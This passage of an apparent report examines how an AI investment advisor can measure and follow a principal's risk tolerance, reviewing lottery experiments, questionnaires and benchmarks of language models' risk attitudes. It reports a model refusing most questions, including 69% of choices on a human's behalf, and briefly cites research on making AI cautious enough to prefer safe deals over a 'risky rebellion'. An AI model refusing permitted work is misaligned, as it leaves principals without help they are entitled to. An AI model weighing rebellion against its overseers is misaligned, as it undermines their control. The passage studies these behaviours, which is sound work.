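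The advisor should also explain how it obtained the values it assigns to outcomes. If they came from choices between gambles, the principal needs to know that they may already include caution. If the advisor used a deliberately pessimistic estimate anywhere, it should show the result without that pessimism.

The result about users' limited attention suggests that few people will want to read all this for every decision. A principal could choose in advance which figures to see, such as the average gain and the chance of losing more than $20,000, and ask for the rest when a decision is large or close. The principal should choose these figures because leaving others out can affect the decision.

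The estimates still depend on judgment, but these disclosures show when that judgment affects the decision. The investment has a positive expected gain under all three estimates of the chance of ruin, so a risk-neutral principal doesn't need to choose among them. For a principal who has the $20,000 shortfall limit and insists on the cautious 95% estimate, 300 attempts without a loss are just enough to satisfy the limit, but 250 would not be. With 250, the less cautious estimates would still allow the investment, so the principal should decide which estimate to use.

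## How well a person's risk tolerance can be measured

An advisor that defers to its principal's risk tolerance must first find out what that tolerance is, and few principals can state it precisely. Economists and psychologists have tried for decades to measure risk tolerance, mostly by having people choose between gambles or by asking them to describe themselves. The two methods often produce different results for the same person.

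### Ten choices between lotteries

The best-known method that uses gambles comes from *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002). Subjects choose ten times between a safe lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the first choice, each lottery has a 1-in-10 chance of paying its higher prize. That chance rises by a tenth with each choice, until both lotteries are certain to pay the higher prize. Everyone should prefer the risky lottery by then, so risk tolerance is measured by how early a subject switches to it.

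A risk-neutral person picks the safe lottery four times. When the chance of the higher prize is 40%, the safe lottery pays $1.76 on average and the risky one $1.60. At 50%, the averages are $1.80 and about $1.98. More cautious people switch later. To turn the switching point into a number, Holt and Laury use the utility function

u(x) = x^(1 − c) / (1 − c)

where x is the prize and c is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. A risk-neutral person has c = 0. A value of 0.5 makes utility proportional to the square root of the prize, and for c = 1 the logarithm takes the formula's place.

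A person with c = 0.5 would choose the safe lottery at a 60% chance, because the average square root of the prize is 1.354 for the safe lottery and 1.304 for the risky one. At 70% the figures are 1.369 and 1.468, so they would switch to the risky lottery after six safe choices. Anyone with c between 0.41 and 0.68 would switch at the same point, so the method gives a range for c rather than an exact value.

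| Safe choices | Range of c | Small prizes | 20 times larger, imaginary | 20 times larger, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Below −0.15 | 8% | 15% | 6% |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 26% | 29% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26% | 16% | 19% |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 13% | 9% | 22% |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | 3% | 3% | 11% |
| 9–10 | Above 1.37 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

Holt and Laury ran sessions with 175 students and business school faculty. With small prizes, 66% were risk-averse, meaning they made more than four safe choices. The share rose to 81% when the prizes were multiplied by 20 and paid in cash, but was only 56% when the larger prizes were imaginary. In a smaller group playing for prizes 90 times the original size, 6 of 18 people refused any chance of getting the lowest prize. Practice doesn't seem to explain the extra caution, because subjects who went back to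 the small prizes afterwards made about as many safe choices as they had at the start.

People therefore seem to underestimate how cautious they will be when the money is real. This matters when an advisor asks a new principal how much they could stand to lose, because no money is at stake yet. Holt and Laury's lotteries involved only gains, so applying the result to losses is tentative. Still, a principal might sensibly start with a limit below the figure they first name and review it after their first real loss.

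In a 1980 study that Holt and Laury cite, the economist Hans Binswanger found that most of the poor farmers he tested in rural India were considerably risk-averse, and more so for larger payoffs. In his type of test, people pick one gamble from a list. A modern version offers a sure €9 at one end and a coin flip between €24 and nothing at the other, with four gambles of increasing risk in between. Making one choice is easier than making the ten in Holt and Laury's test, but it sorts people into broader groups.

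A measured coefficient also depends on the theory used to calculate it. The miser, who values every dollar equally, would make six safe choices on Holt and Laury's list. An advisor might infer from those choices that c is between 0.41 and 0.68. If it applied any value in that range to the miser's $100,000, it would accept the original coin bet, which the miser would refuse.

### Scales and questionnaires

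Asking people about themselves is quicker. On a general scale, they rate how willing they are to take risks. On domain-specific scales, they answer separate questions about areas such as investing, gambling, health, recreation and social life, because someone who goes white-water rafting may keep all their savings in cash. Other questionnaires measure how much people engage in risky behavior, such as how many cigarettes they smoke a day.

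Most investor questionnaires rely on self-report. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) notes that financial companies often use self-report scales to meet their legal duty to assess a client's risk tolerance. Many economists distrust such answers because nothing is at stake when people call themselves bold. They prefer behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or deciding how far to inflate a simulated balloon that may burst.

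### How badly the methods disagree

Frey and colleagues compared these approaches by giving 39 measures to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin in day-long sessions. They looked at correlations, which are 1 when two measures agree perfectly about how people differ and 0 when they are unrelated. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, later did the same for 358 measures from long-running surveys with a total of 579,114 respondents.

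| Average correlation | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Between self-report scales | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Between counts of risky activities | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Between behavioural tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Between self-report scales and behavioural tasks | 0.06 | About 0.1 or less |

*An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites a rule of thumb that two measures of the same thing should correlate at 0.5 or higher, and none of these averages reaches 0.5. When Frey and colleagues ranked the participants from boldest to most cautious on each behavioural task, the rankings agreed barely more than random rankings would.

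Andreas Pedroni and colleagues published a companion paper the same year that focuses on the behavioural tasks and, according to the University of Basel, uses the same data. *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* (Holzmeister and Stefan, 2020) reports that Pedroni and colleagues found substantial variation across six tasks, even after accounting for measurement error and numeracy. People also did not consistently follow one theory of choice, such as expected utility, from task to task.

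Holzmeister and Stefan tested 198 students in Innsbruck, who each completed four tasks. Correlations between tasks ranged from 0.22 to 0.37. But Holzmeister and Stefan warn that correlations can mislead, because two tasks can rank people in the same order even if one makes everyone look bold and the other makes everyone look cautious. So they also checked whether each pair of tasks gave overlapping ranges of c for the same student. On average, the ranges overlapped for 2.8 of the six pairs, compared with 1.3 for simulated people choosing at random.

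An advisor's recommendation can depend on which task is used to measure risk tolerance. The table below gives the value of c that Holzmeister and Stefan estimated for the whole group from each task. The last column applies that value to the coin bet for a principal with $100,000.

| Task | Estimated c | Value of accepting the coin bet |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one gamble from a list | 0.39 | $105,400 |
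| Holt and Laury's ten pairs | 0.60 | $102,800 |
| Collect boxes, one of which hides a bomb | 0.63 | $102,500 |
| Choose between a gamble and various sure amounts | 0.84 | $99,900 |

All four estimates describe the same group of students, but an advisor using any of the first three would accept the bet, while one using the last would narrowly decline it.

### Whether error explains the disagreement

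People answer inconsistently even when the method stays the same. In *Within-Subject Intra- and Inter-Method Consistency of Two Experimental Risk Attitude Elicitation Methods*, subjects went through a list like Holt and Laury's twice. The results were consistent for the group but far from consistent for individuals.

Such noise limits how well any two measures can agree. Bagaïni and colleagues estimate each type's reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, at 0.61 for self-report scales and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. Even if a self-report scale and a behavioural task measured the same thing, the highest correlation we could expect between them is the square root of 0.61 × 0.25, or about 0.39. The actual correlation is about a quarter of that. Frey and colleagues corrected their correlations for error in this way, and the gap between self-reports and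 behavioural tasks remained. In the larger dataset, differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed, compared with 11% for whether two measures concerned the same area of life.

Error accounts for more of the disagreement among the behavioural tasks. Correlations between lottery tasks rise substantially when researchers have people repeat a task and use the second set of answers to correct for noise. Crosetto and Filippin (2016), in *A Theoretical and Experimental Appraisal of Five Risk Elicitation Methods*, used simulations to show that the mechanics of each task produce some of the disagreement, but the results from real subjects varied more than the simulations could explain.

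Some tasks also measure skill with numbers. *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement* found that more numerate people were more likely to choose whichever option had the higher expected value, so they look bold when that option is the risky one and cautious when it is the safe one. According to *Holt-Laury as a gumball machine*, children and people with little education struggle to complete Holt and Laury's list consistently, so their answers may reflect the task's difficulty more than their caution.

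Another possibility is that people really accept more risk in some settings than in others. After each task, Holzmeister and Stefan asked their subjects to rate how risky their decision had been, on a scale from 1 to 7. People gave higher ratings where they had taken more risk, so they seemed to be aware of how much risk they were taking. Holzmeister and Stefan therefore hesitate to call the variation inconsistent. If they are right, better measurement won't produce a single number that an advisor can use in every setting.

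People do have some general tendency to take or avoid risks, though. Frey and colleagues extracted a common factor from their measures, much as psychologists extract general intelligence from a set of tests. This factor accounted for about 19% of all the variation. It was reflected in self-reports and in actual smoking and drinking, but accounted for almost none of the variation in behavioural tasks. When 109 participants returned after six months, their scores on the factor correlated at 0.85 with their earlier scores. The average correlation was 0.68 for individual self-report scales and 0.46 for behavioural tasks.

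People's self-reported risk tolerance matches their earlier answers less closely as more time passes. Bagaïni and colleagues find that self-reports are most stable in middle age, so an advisor should trust an old answer less if the person gave it at 22 than at 50.

The self-report scales thus perform better than many economists would expect. They may still not measure the attitude an advisor needs to know, because people can be consistently wrong about themselves. Evidence from real decisions hasn't settled whether the behavioural tasks measure it either. *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior* (Schneider and Sutter, 2026) describes the link between measured risk aversion and behaviour outside the laboratory as somewhat mixed, and suggests measurement error as a possible reason.

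### Written instructions or past choices

An AI advisor can estimate a person's risk tolerance from their own description of it or from their past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?*, by the economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang, compares the two methods in a study of 267 adults in the United States.

In the first part, each person chose between 13 pairs of lotteries. Two of the pairs were easy, for instance because one lottery was plainly better, and five were hard. The other six tested for inconsistencies like those Allais described. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on it. In the second part, they made 13 new choices themselves. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, tried to predict these from the person's earlier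 choices, and another from the written instructions. Bonuses could depend on what the agents chose, so participants had reason to write clearly.

| What the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| All 13 earlier choices | 74% |

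The agent given a person's past choices did better than the one given written instructions, but only by about four choices in every 130. It needed only two past choices to match the written instructions, if they came from the hard pairs or the Allais-type pairs. Easy pairs reveal little because nearly everyone answers them the same way. A conventional economic model fitted to the same 13 past choices got 75% right, so the language model had no special advantage in predicting what participants would choose.

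The main weakness of the participants' instructions seems to have been how they were written. When Claude wrote instructions for each person from their 13 choices, an agent following them did about as well as one that saw the choices directly. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own. Participants were much more likely to use words such as "highest" and "chance", while Claude more often wrote about expected value. Length and vocabulary may not have been enough by themselves, because when Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, its instructions did no better than the participants'. GPT-5.4 did reach 74% when it followed Claude's instructions.

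Results varied widely between people. The agent based on past choices did better for 46% of participants, the agent based on written instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. For people whose choices never showed an Allais-type inconsistency, the instruction-based agent was not significantly less accurate. Each such inconsistency lowered the accuracy of the instruction-based agent by about 4 percentage points and that of the choice-based agent by about 2.6. This would make sense if people with more of these inconsistencies have more complicated attitudes to risk, which are harder to describe.

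Participants could not tell which method suited them. Each had to hand some decisions to one of the two agents. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that predicted them better, which is not significantly more than chance. Most chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. An advisor therefore shouldn't choose a method by asking a new principal which one they prefer. It could instead make some test predictions with each method and show the principal the results.

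On the hard pairs, even the choice-based agent was right only 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the misses probably reflect the participants' own inconsistency, since no agent can perfectly predict people who answer the same question differently on different days. Because the experiment scored the agents against what people chose, it can't show whether those choices were wise or whether people would stand by them on reflection.

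### Working with a rough measurement

Clatterbuck and colleagues propose starting by classifying users by risk attitude instead of modelling each person's preferences in detail. An advisor might sort users into cautious, moderate and bold, and give each class a different default. This avoids false precision, and users can understand and dispute a label more easily than a coefficient of 0.57.

Sorting people into broad classes of risk tolerance doesn't remove measurement noise. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and a third of people fall into each of three classes, from cautious to bold. If people took a self-report scale with reliability 0.61 twice, only about 54% would land in the same class both times. For a behavioural task with reliability 0.25, the figure would be about 40%, compared with 33% by chance, and about one person in six would move between cautious and bold. A class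 is therefore better used as a starting point that the principal can change than as a fixed setting.

Averaging three self-report measures of risk tolerance raises reliability from 0.61 to above 0.8, a common standard for repeated measurements, if the errors in each answer are independent. Behavioural tasks would take twelve measurements to reach 0.8. Frey and colleagues note that repeated self-reports also predict risky behaviour better than a single one. *A comparison of risk preference elicitation methods and presentation formats* describes legislation that requires pension funds and insurers to ask about risk attitudes at least every five years. That may catch lasting changes, but it is too infrequent to average out noise. An advisor could ask a few questions in the first month and repeat them every year, or whenever the principal's circumstances change. It should not move the principal's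 savings because of one unusual answer.

A robo-advisor could also learn from the portfolios its clients choose, which involve real money and require no questionnaire. The difficulty is working out why someone chose a portfolio. In a standard model from finance, the proportion of savings to keep in shares is

(expected return on shares − safe return) / (c × variance of the return on shares)

With the returns from the earlier retirement example (an average of 7% for shares, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, and 2% for the safe asset), a client with 43% in shares has a c of about 4. If the client expects shares to return only 4.5%, the same portfolio implies a c of about 2. A robo-advisor that assumed the client expected 7% would treat pessimism about shares as caution, and would keep recommending too few of them even after correcting the client's forecast. A client saving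 for a tax bill might hold the same portfolio for another reason. And if the client simply accepted the portfolio the robo-advisor suggested, the estimate of c would reflect the robo-advisor's own advice.

Software that learns from choices can also go wrong by assuming that people maximise expected utility. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with robots moving among people, where collisions are rare but serious. It compared a learner that made the usual assumption with one that allowed for people's tendency to give extra weight to losses and to unlikely disasters. When the preferences came from users with that tendency, the second learner chose substantially better. The experiments are preliminary and don't concern investing, but a robo-advisor that observed only the miser's portfolio would face the same problem.

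### When words and choices conflict

Stated and revealed tolerance often differ. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, the Claude agent given instructions and the one given past choices disagreed on 25% of the choices. When Claude received both, it followed the instructions in 67% of these cases. GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of the cases where its own two agents disagreed. So the outcome currently depends partly on which company's model the principal uses, and few principals will know this.

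The advisor should first consider what kind of statement the principal made. "Never lose more than $25,000 on one bet" is an instruction, and the advisor should obey it even if the principal risked $40,000 twice last year. The principal may have written the rule because they regretted those bets, and some people do not endorse the attitude toward risk that they usually act on. An advisor that let past choices override a new limit would prevent the principal from using that limit to become more careful.

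"I'm fairly comfortable with risk" could describe almost anyone, but the principal's past choices help the advisor work out what it means. If the principal has turned down every bet that could lose more than $5,000, the advisor should hesitate before treating "fairly comfortable" as permission to risk $40,000. The advisor may learn more from asking two or three well-chosen questions than from a longer description.

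When a decision is large enough to justify interrupting the principal, the advisor should ask about that decision. For the coin bet, it could set out the two outcomes and say that the principal's self-description seems to favour accepting while their past choices favour declining. The advisor then doesn't need to infer the principal's attitude to one kind of risk from answers about another. The principal can also explain the conflict, perhaps that they were short of cash last year.

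If the principal can't be reached, the advisor can look for an option that suits both readings of the principal's risk tolerance, such as a smaller share of the bet. If there isn't one, the advisor should usually follow the more cautious reading, because the principal can often take a similar bet later but can't recover money already lost. This rule costs bold principals money, so the advisor should report what it turned down and let them change the default.

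The success of Claude's instructions suggests a way to prevent some of these conflicts. The advisor could draft a description of the principal's risk tolerance from their past choices, with examples in dollars, and ask the principal to correct it. The draft would be more informative than what most people write for themselves, and the principal could remove any habit they don't want the advisor to copy. Ellis and Huang did not test whether people would notice errors in such a draft. Since their participants were poor judges of which agent understood them, the draft should include a few specific bets that the advisor would accept or refuse, which are easier to check than a general description.

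## Whether AI systems follow the risk tolerance they are given

A principal can tell an advisor how much risk to take or rely on the advisor's default. Researchers have measured the defaults of recent models in some detail, but they know much less about whether those models can match the level of caution a principal asks for.

### What models do by default

Mikaelson and colleagues tested nine models from eight companies. In their basic task, a model chooses between a sure amount of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The tokens have no value outside the game. The sure amount varies from 5 to 15 tokens, and each model repeats each version 50 times.

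The sure amounts rise in whole tokens, so a model that gambles when offered 9 and takes the sure amount when offered 10 has a certainty equivalent of 9.5. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so 9.5 counts as risk-neutral.

The scores of OpenAI's full-size models have moved steadily towards that figure. GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 reached 9.29 and GPT-5.6 reached 9.49. The smaller versions' scores changed less steadily, but by GPT-5.6 they were all within half a token of risk neutrality.

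The likely explanation is that newer models calculate the expected value and act on it. Older models were closer to risk-neutral when the format made the calculation easy, such as when they could write out their reasoning first. Two other language models classified 13,538 replies in which a model had turned down the option with the higher expected value. Most of the older models had calculated the expected value correctly, then chose based on the details of the story. Newer models ignore the story more often. Among replies that chose the higher expected value, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

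Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that what a model writes may not show how it reached its answer. But if they are right, the models have changed more in how much weight they give the average than in their ability to calculate it. An advisor like this will accept the coin bet for the miser unless an instruction stops it.

### Choosing for a human

The same benchmark varied who would receive the tokens. When the recipient was a human, the model's task was to estimate what that person would prefer.

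| Model | For a human | For itself | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 7.76 | 9.60 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.98 | 9.10 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 8.34 | 9.50 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.10 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.46 | 9.64 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.48 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.58 | 10.44 | 9.86 |

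Five of the nine models were clearly more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at the same point for everyone, even when the researchers made each of the human's tokens worth $10. That change lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's switching point by a further 0.67 tokens.

Even the most cautious of these defaults is bold by human standards. The miser would value an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing at 5 tokens, and the least risk-averse of Holzmeister and Stefan's four estimates for their students implies a value of about 6.4. The miser and the students would therefore take a sure 7 tokens over the gamble, while Kimi K3 and Opus 5 would both choose the gamble.

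### Larger stakes and different wording

A model's attitude to small gambles is a poor guide to how it treats large ones. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their expected value, and raised the expected value from $10 to $10 million. Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed close to risk-neutral throughout, but the other four models in the comparison grew more cautious. The table gives their approximate risk premiums, as a share of the gamble's expected value, beside the premiums two familiar principals would want.

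| | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Principal with logarithmic utility and $100,000 | 0% | 13% |
| Miser | 25% | 25% |

The principal with logarithmic utility wants caution to grow with the stakes, so this isn't necessarily a fault. The miser wants the same proportional caution at every scale, and Sonnet 5 comes close to that level only at $10 million. But a principal who tests an advisor with $1,000 and then hands over their retirement savings may get a different attitude to risk. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect neutrality over tokens also doesn't hold in general.

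Irrelevant changes in wording affect some models too. The benchmark measures stability by how far the certainty equivalent moves when someone repeats or rephrases the question, so a higher number means a less stable model. Repeating the same question gave a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens for Opus 5 and no more than 0.034 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but these figures show it was the least stable. Presenting the sure amounts together instead of one at a time moved Opus 5's switching point by 1.46 tokens, more than the gap between its choices for a human and for itself.

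Opus 5 does respond to details that ought to matter. In one scenario, a manager of teachers' pensions chooses between a fund with a guaranteed return and one with an even chance of returning 12% or 2% a year. Opus 5 noted that the second had the higher average return but chose the first, because the pension fund owed fixed payments it might be unable to meet after ten bad years. In effect, it was taking account of the pension fund's risk capacity. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly cautious in this scenario, but they stayed near risk-neutral in nearly all the others, whatever legal or ethical constraints the story contained. Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of the thirteen scenarios.

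The researchers excluded Claude Opus 5.5 from their main analysis because it refused so many questions, including 69% of those about choosing tokens for a human. In one scenario about an AI's own autonomy, the model refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when the sure option came first. The benchmark doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so it can't show whether the drift towards expected value continues in them.

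A principal can get a different risk attitude by choosing a different model, but the range may be narrow. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, compared six slightly older models with 100 people on steering a drone, sorting patients by urgency and investing. They asked how dangerous each situation was before asking for a decision, so they could distinguish a model that misjudges danger from one that accepts it. Five of the models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest of the six with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. The models covered a narrower range of attitudes than the people, so a very cautious or very bold principal may find no model that suits them by default.

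### Moving in the right direction

Those principals will have to rely on instructions, which can move an advisor's risk tolerance in the wrong direction or too far in the right one. Suppose a principal would pay $4 for an even chance of $10 or nothing, an advisor would pay $5 by default, and the principal asks it to be more cautious. If the advisor goes up to $6, it has become less cautious. If it drops to $1, it has become more cautious but will turn down many bets that the principal wants. A test that checks only for more caution would count the drop to $1 as a success.

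Most of the evidence on instructions concerns whether they shift a model's risk tolerance in the intended direction. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave three older models Charles Schwab's investor questionnaire. They told each model to suppose it was a risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking individual, and repeated the questionnaire 100 times for each label. Higher scores mean more tolerance for risk.

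| Label in the prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk label | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Risk-averse | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Risk-neutral | 21.7 | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| Risk-seeking | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |

All three models' scores shifted substantially in the right direction. But the labels have no correct score, so the results can't show whether a model shifted too far. The label also changed answers that perhaps should have stayed the same. Gemini's score for how long it planned to invest fell from 18 to 10 when the prompt described it as risk-seeking, while GPT-4o's rose slightly. A principal who asked for more risk could therefore also get a different investment horizon. Moreover, answering a questionnaire is easier than investing consistently with the answers.

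*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) gave models an exact risk tolerance by telling them that they would pay $4, $5 or $6 for a coin toss worth $10 or nothing, which makes them risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking, respectively. The models then bid in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

In such an auction, a bidder who knows what the item is worth to them should bid that amount, whatever their attitude to risk. Suppose the item is worth $30 to the bidder. If the highest rival bid is $20, the bidder pays $20 whether they bid $25 or $30. If the highest rival bid is $27, a bidder who bids $25 loses an item they could have bought for $3 less than it is worth to them. Bidding low can therefore cost them money, and it never protects them from a loss.

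Without a risk instruction, the four models, all from 2025 or earlier, bid $2.67 too little on average. With the risk-averse instruction, they bid $4.71 too little. The risk-seeking instruction made Claude 3.5 Haiku bid $8.40 too much on average but affected the other three models less. In a separate school-ranking task, where honest rankings were always best, the risk-averse instruction raised the error rate from about 4% to 19%. The models seem to have treated the instruction as a general style of behaviour and applied it even where it could only worsen their results. Because the right response was to change nothing, these results don't show whether the models could match the $4 level in a choice where it mattered.

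The instructions changed the models' wording more reliably than their bids. The risk-seeking instruction raised the share of bidding plans that used aggressive language from 6% to 66%, but the average size of the errors across all four models hardly changed. When Zhu and colleagues instead explained that a bid determines whether you win, not what you pay, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95, though the plans rarely mentioned this. A principal therefore can't tell from an advisor's explanations whether the advisor has understood how much risk the principal wants.

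### Guessing the principal's attitude

An advisor might try to work out a principal's risk tolerance from what it knows about them. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) gave two small models descriptions of 400 invented people. Llama 3 classified 44% of the men as risk-loving but only 4% of the women. When asked to invest $10 for each person, it put an average of $6.33 into shares for the men and $5.11 for the women.

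These differences disappeared when the models chose between lotteries and sure amounts on each person's behalf. The estimated risk attitudes were almost identical for men and women and did not differ significantly by age. The models could give a person a plausible label and still not act on it in a harder task.

Liu, Yang and Tam then trained models to prefer statements that matched each person's label, and report much better results on complex decisions. But the labels came from the same kind of classification, so they reflected the person's description rather than any choice the person had made. Even if the averages for men and women are accurate, a model trained this way will take too much risk for a cautious man and too little for a bold woman. A deferential advisor needs to use its own principal's attitude to risk, and imitating group averages better could make its mistakes more consistent.

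Ellis and Huang's experiment comes closer to what a principal needs because it scored agents against real people's choices. Agents following written instructions predicted 71% of those choices.

### When training overrides the instruction

Training for other purposes can change how a model responds to instructions about risk. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) trained five models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. A 10% rise in a model's score on ethical questions was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its risk-taking. The helpfulness and honesty examples had this effect even though they didn't mention risk.

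The largest changes were in a small, early Mistral model that had few safeguards to begin with. Ouyang and colleagues gave it $10, told it which risk attitude to adopt, and let it stake any part of the money on a bet with a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing it.

| Instruction | Average stake before training | Average stake after training |
|---|---|---|
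| Risk-loving | $8.16 | $0 |
| Risk-neutral | $7.16 | $0 |
| Risk-averse | $1.78 | $0 |

Each dollar staked gains about 15 cents on average, so a risk-neutral investor should stake the full $10. Before training, the model changed its stake in the right direction when given a risk tolerance, but it fell almost $3 short of $10 when told to be risk-neutral. After training, the instruction made no difference to its stake. When the choice was between shares and government bonds, the trained model still invested some money, but it invested slightly more when told to be risk-averse than when told to be risk-neutral. A version trained only on harmlessness still followed the instructions, staking $9.00 when told to be risk-loving and $0.10 when told to be risk-averse.

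This is hard to reconcile with the benchmark, since companies train their newest models heavily for safety and most of those models are close to risk-neutral. Perhaps other parts of their training lead them to calculate averages, or training on fewer than 200 examples affects a small model more crudely than a company's full process affects a large one. Opus 5 and the refusals of Opus 5.5 are consistent with safety training sometimes producing caution, but Mikaelson and colleagues could not identify the cause. The Mistral result does show that a model can completely ignore an instruction about risk, which a principal would discover only by trying different instructions.

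Developers can also train for a chosen level of caution. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a small model to be cautious over small sums and then tested it with astronomically large ones. They studied an AI's attitude to its own resources because a cautious AI with bad goals might accept a safe deal with humans instead of attempting a risky rebellion. The untrained model chose the safe option 2% of the time. That rose to about 70% after training on worked examples, 52% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39% when the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity directly. The caution carried over to the larger sums, but even the best method failed about 30% of the time, which is too often for a reliable safeguard, and the researchers don't claim otherwise.

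Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, set the same numerical target, again for an AI's own resources. They described the desired character in writing and included the utility function

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

where x is in dollars. An agent with this function values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38. It should take a sure $39 and refuse a sure $37, so gambles close to that point show whether a model has learned the right amount of caution.

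All four models behaved much as intended when the description was in the prompt. Training the description into the models, so that it no longer had to be in the prompt, worked better for Google's Gemma models than for Alibaba's Qwen models. But the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every gamble near the switching point, a problem that the main test did not reveal because the model matched the prompted version there.

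The trained caution carried over only weakly to choices about a user's money. That is probably good for the user, since an attitude that makes an AI content with small payments would be a terrible one to apply to someone's savings. With this utility function, the coin bet would be as bad as losing about $39,930 for certain, because the function gives almost no value to the $60,000 win.

An adjustable risk setting would be more useful to a principal than a fixed character. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one built to reduce harmful text. The model takes a number that sets what share of its possible answers, starting from the worst, it should concentrate on improving, much as expected shortfall looks only at the worst 5% of results. Users can change the number without retraining the model. Feeding it directly into some of the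 model's parameters controlled the risk more reliably than writing it in the prompt. The method may not work for investments, but it suggests that a developer who wants an AI advisor to follow a precise risk level may need to build that into the model rather than rely on the prompt.

### What to check before delegating

A principal can test an advisor on the coin bet by varying the chance of heads. The advisor should start accepting at 40% for a risk-neutral principal, 52% for one with logarithmic utility and 63% for the miser. If the miser writes "be careful" and the advisor starts accepting at 50%, the instruction has made the advisor more cautious, but not cautious enough. The miser can then reword the instruction or add examples of bets to accept and refuse, and test again.

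The test should use the sums that the advisor will handle. It should also repeat the same questions in a different order and in separate conversations, since a switching point that changes with how the questions are presented doesn't predict what the advisor will do later. The principal should also count refusals, because an advisor that won't answer is no help in an emergency.

Giving the advisor opposite instructions tests whether it responds to them at all. If it makes the same choices when told to be bold and when told to be careful, it is following its training, like the Mistral model. The test can also usefully include a few choices where caution should make no difference, such as two bets with identical odds where one pays more in every outcome. An advisor that changes its answer to these is acting bold or careful without understanding the instruction's purpose.

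Checking that an advisor obeys a firm limit takes more tests than checking its general attitude to risk. Suppose the principal has said never to risk more than $25,000 on one bet, and the advisor breaks this rule in one out of twenty cases where a larger bet is tempting. It would still pass 20 independent tests of such cases about 36% of the time. The principal needs 59 tests without a breach to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in twenty, and 299 for one in a hundred. Software can easily run that many tests, but the principal has to repeat them when the developer changes the model, which may happen without notice. If a single breach would be ruinous, no practical number of tests is enough, and the principal needs a separate program that blocks any bet over the limit.
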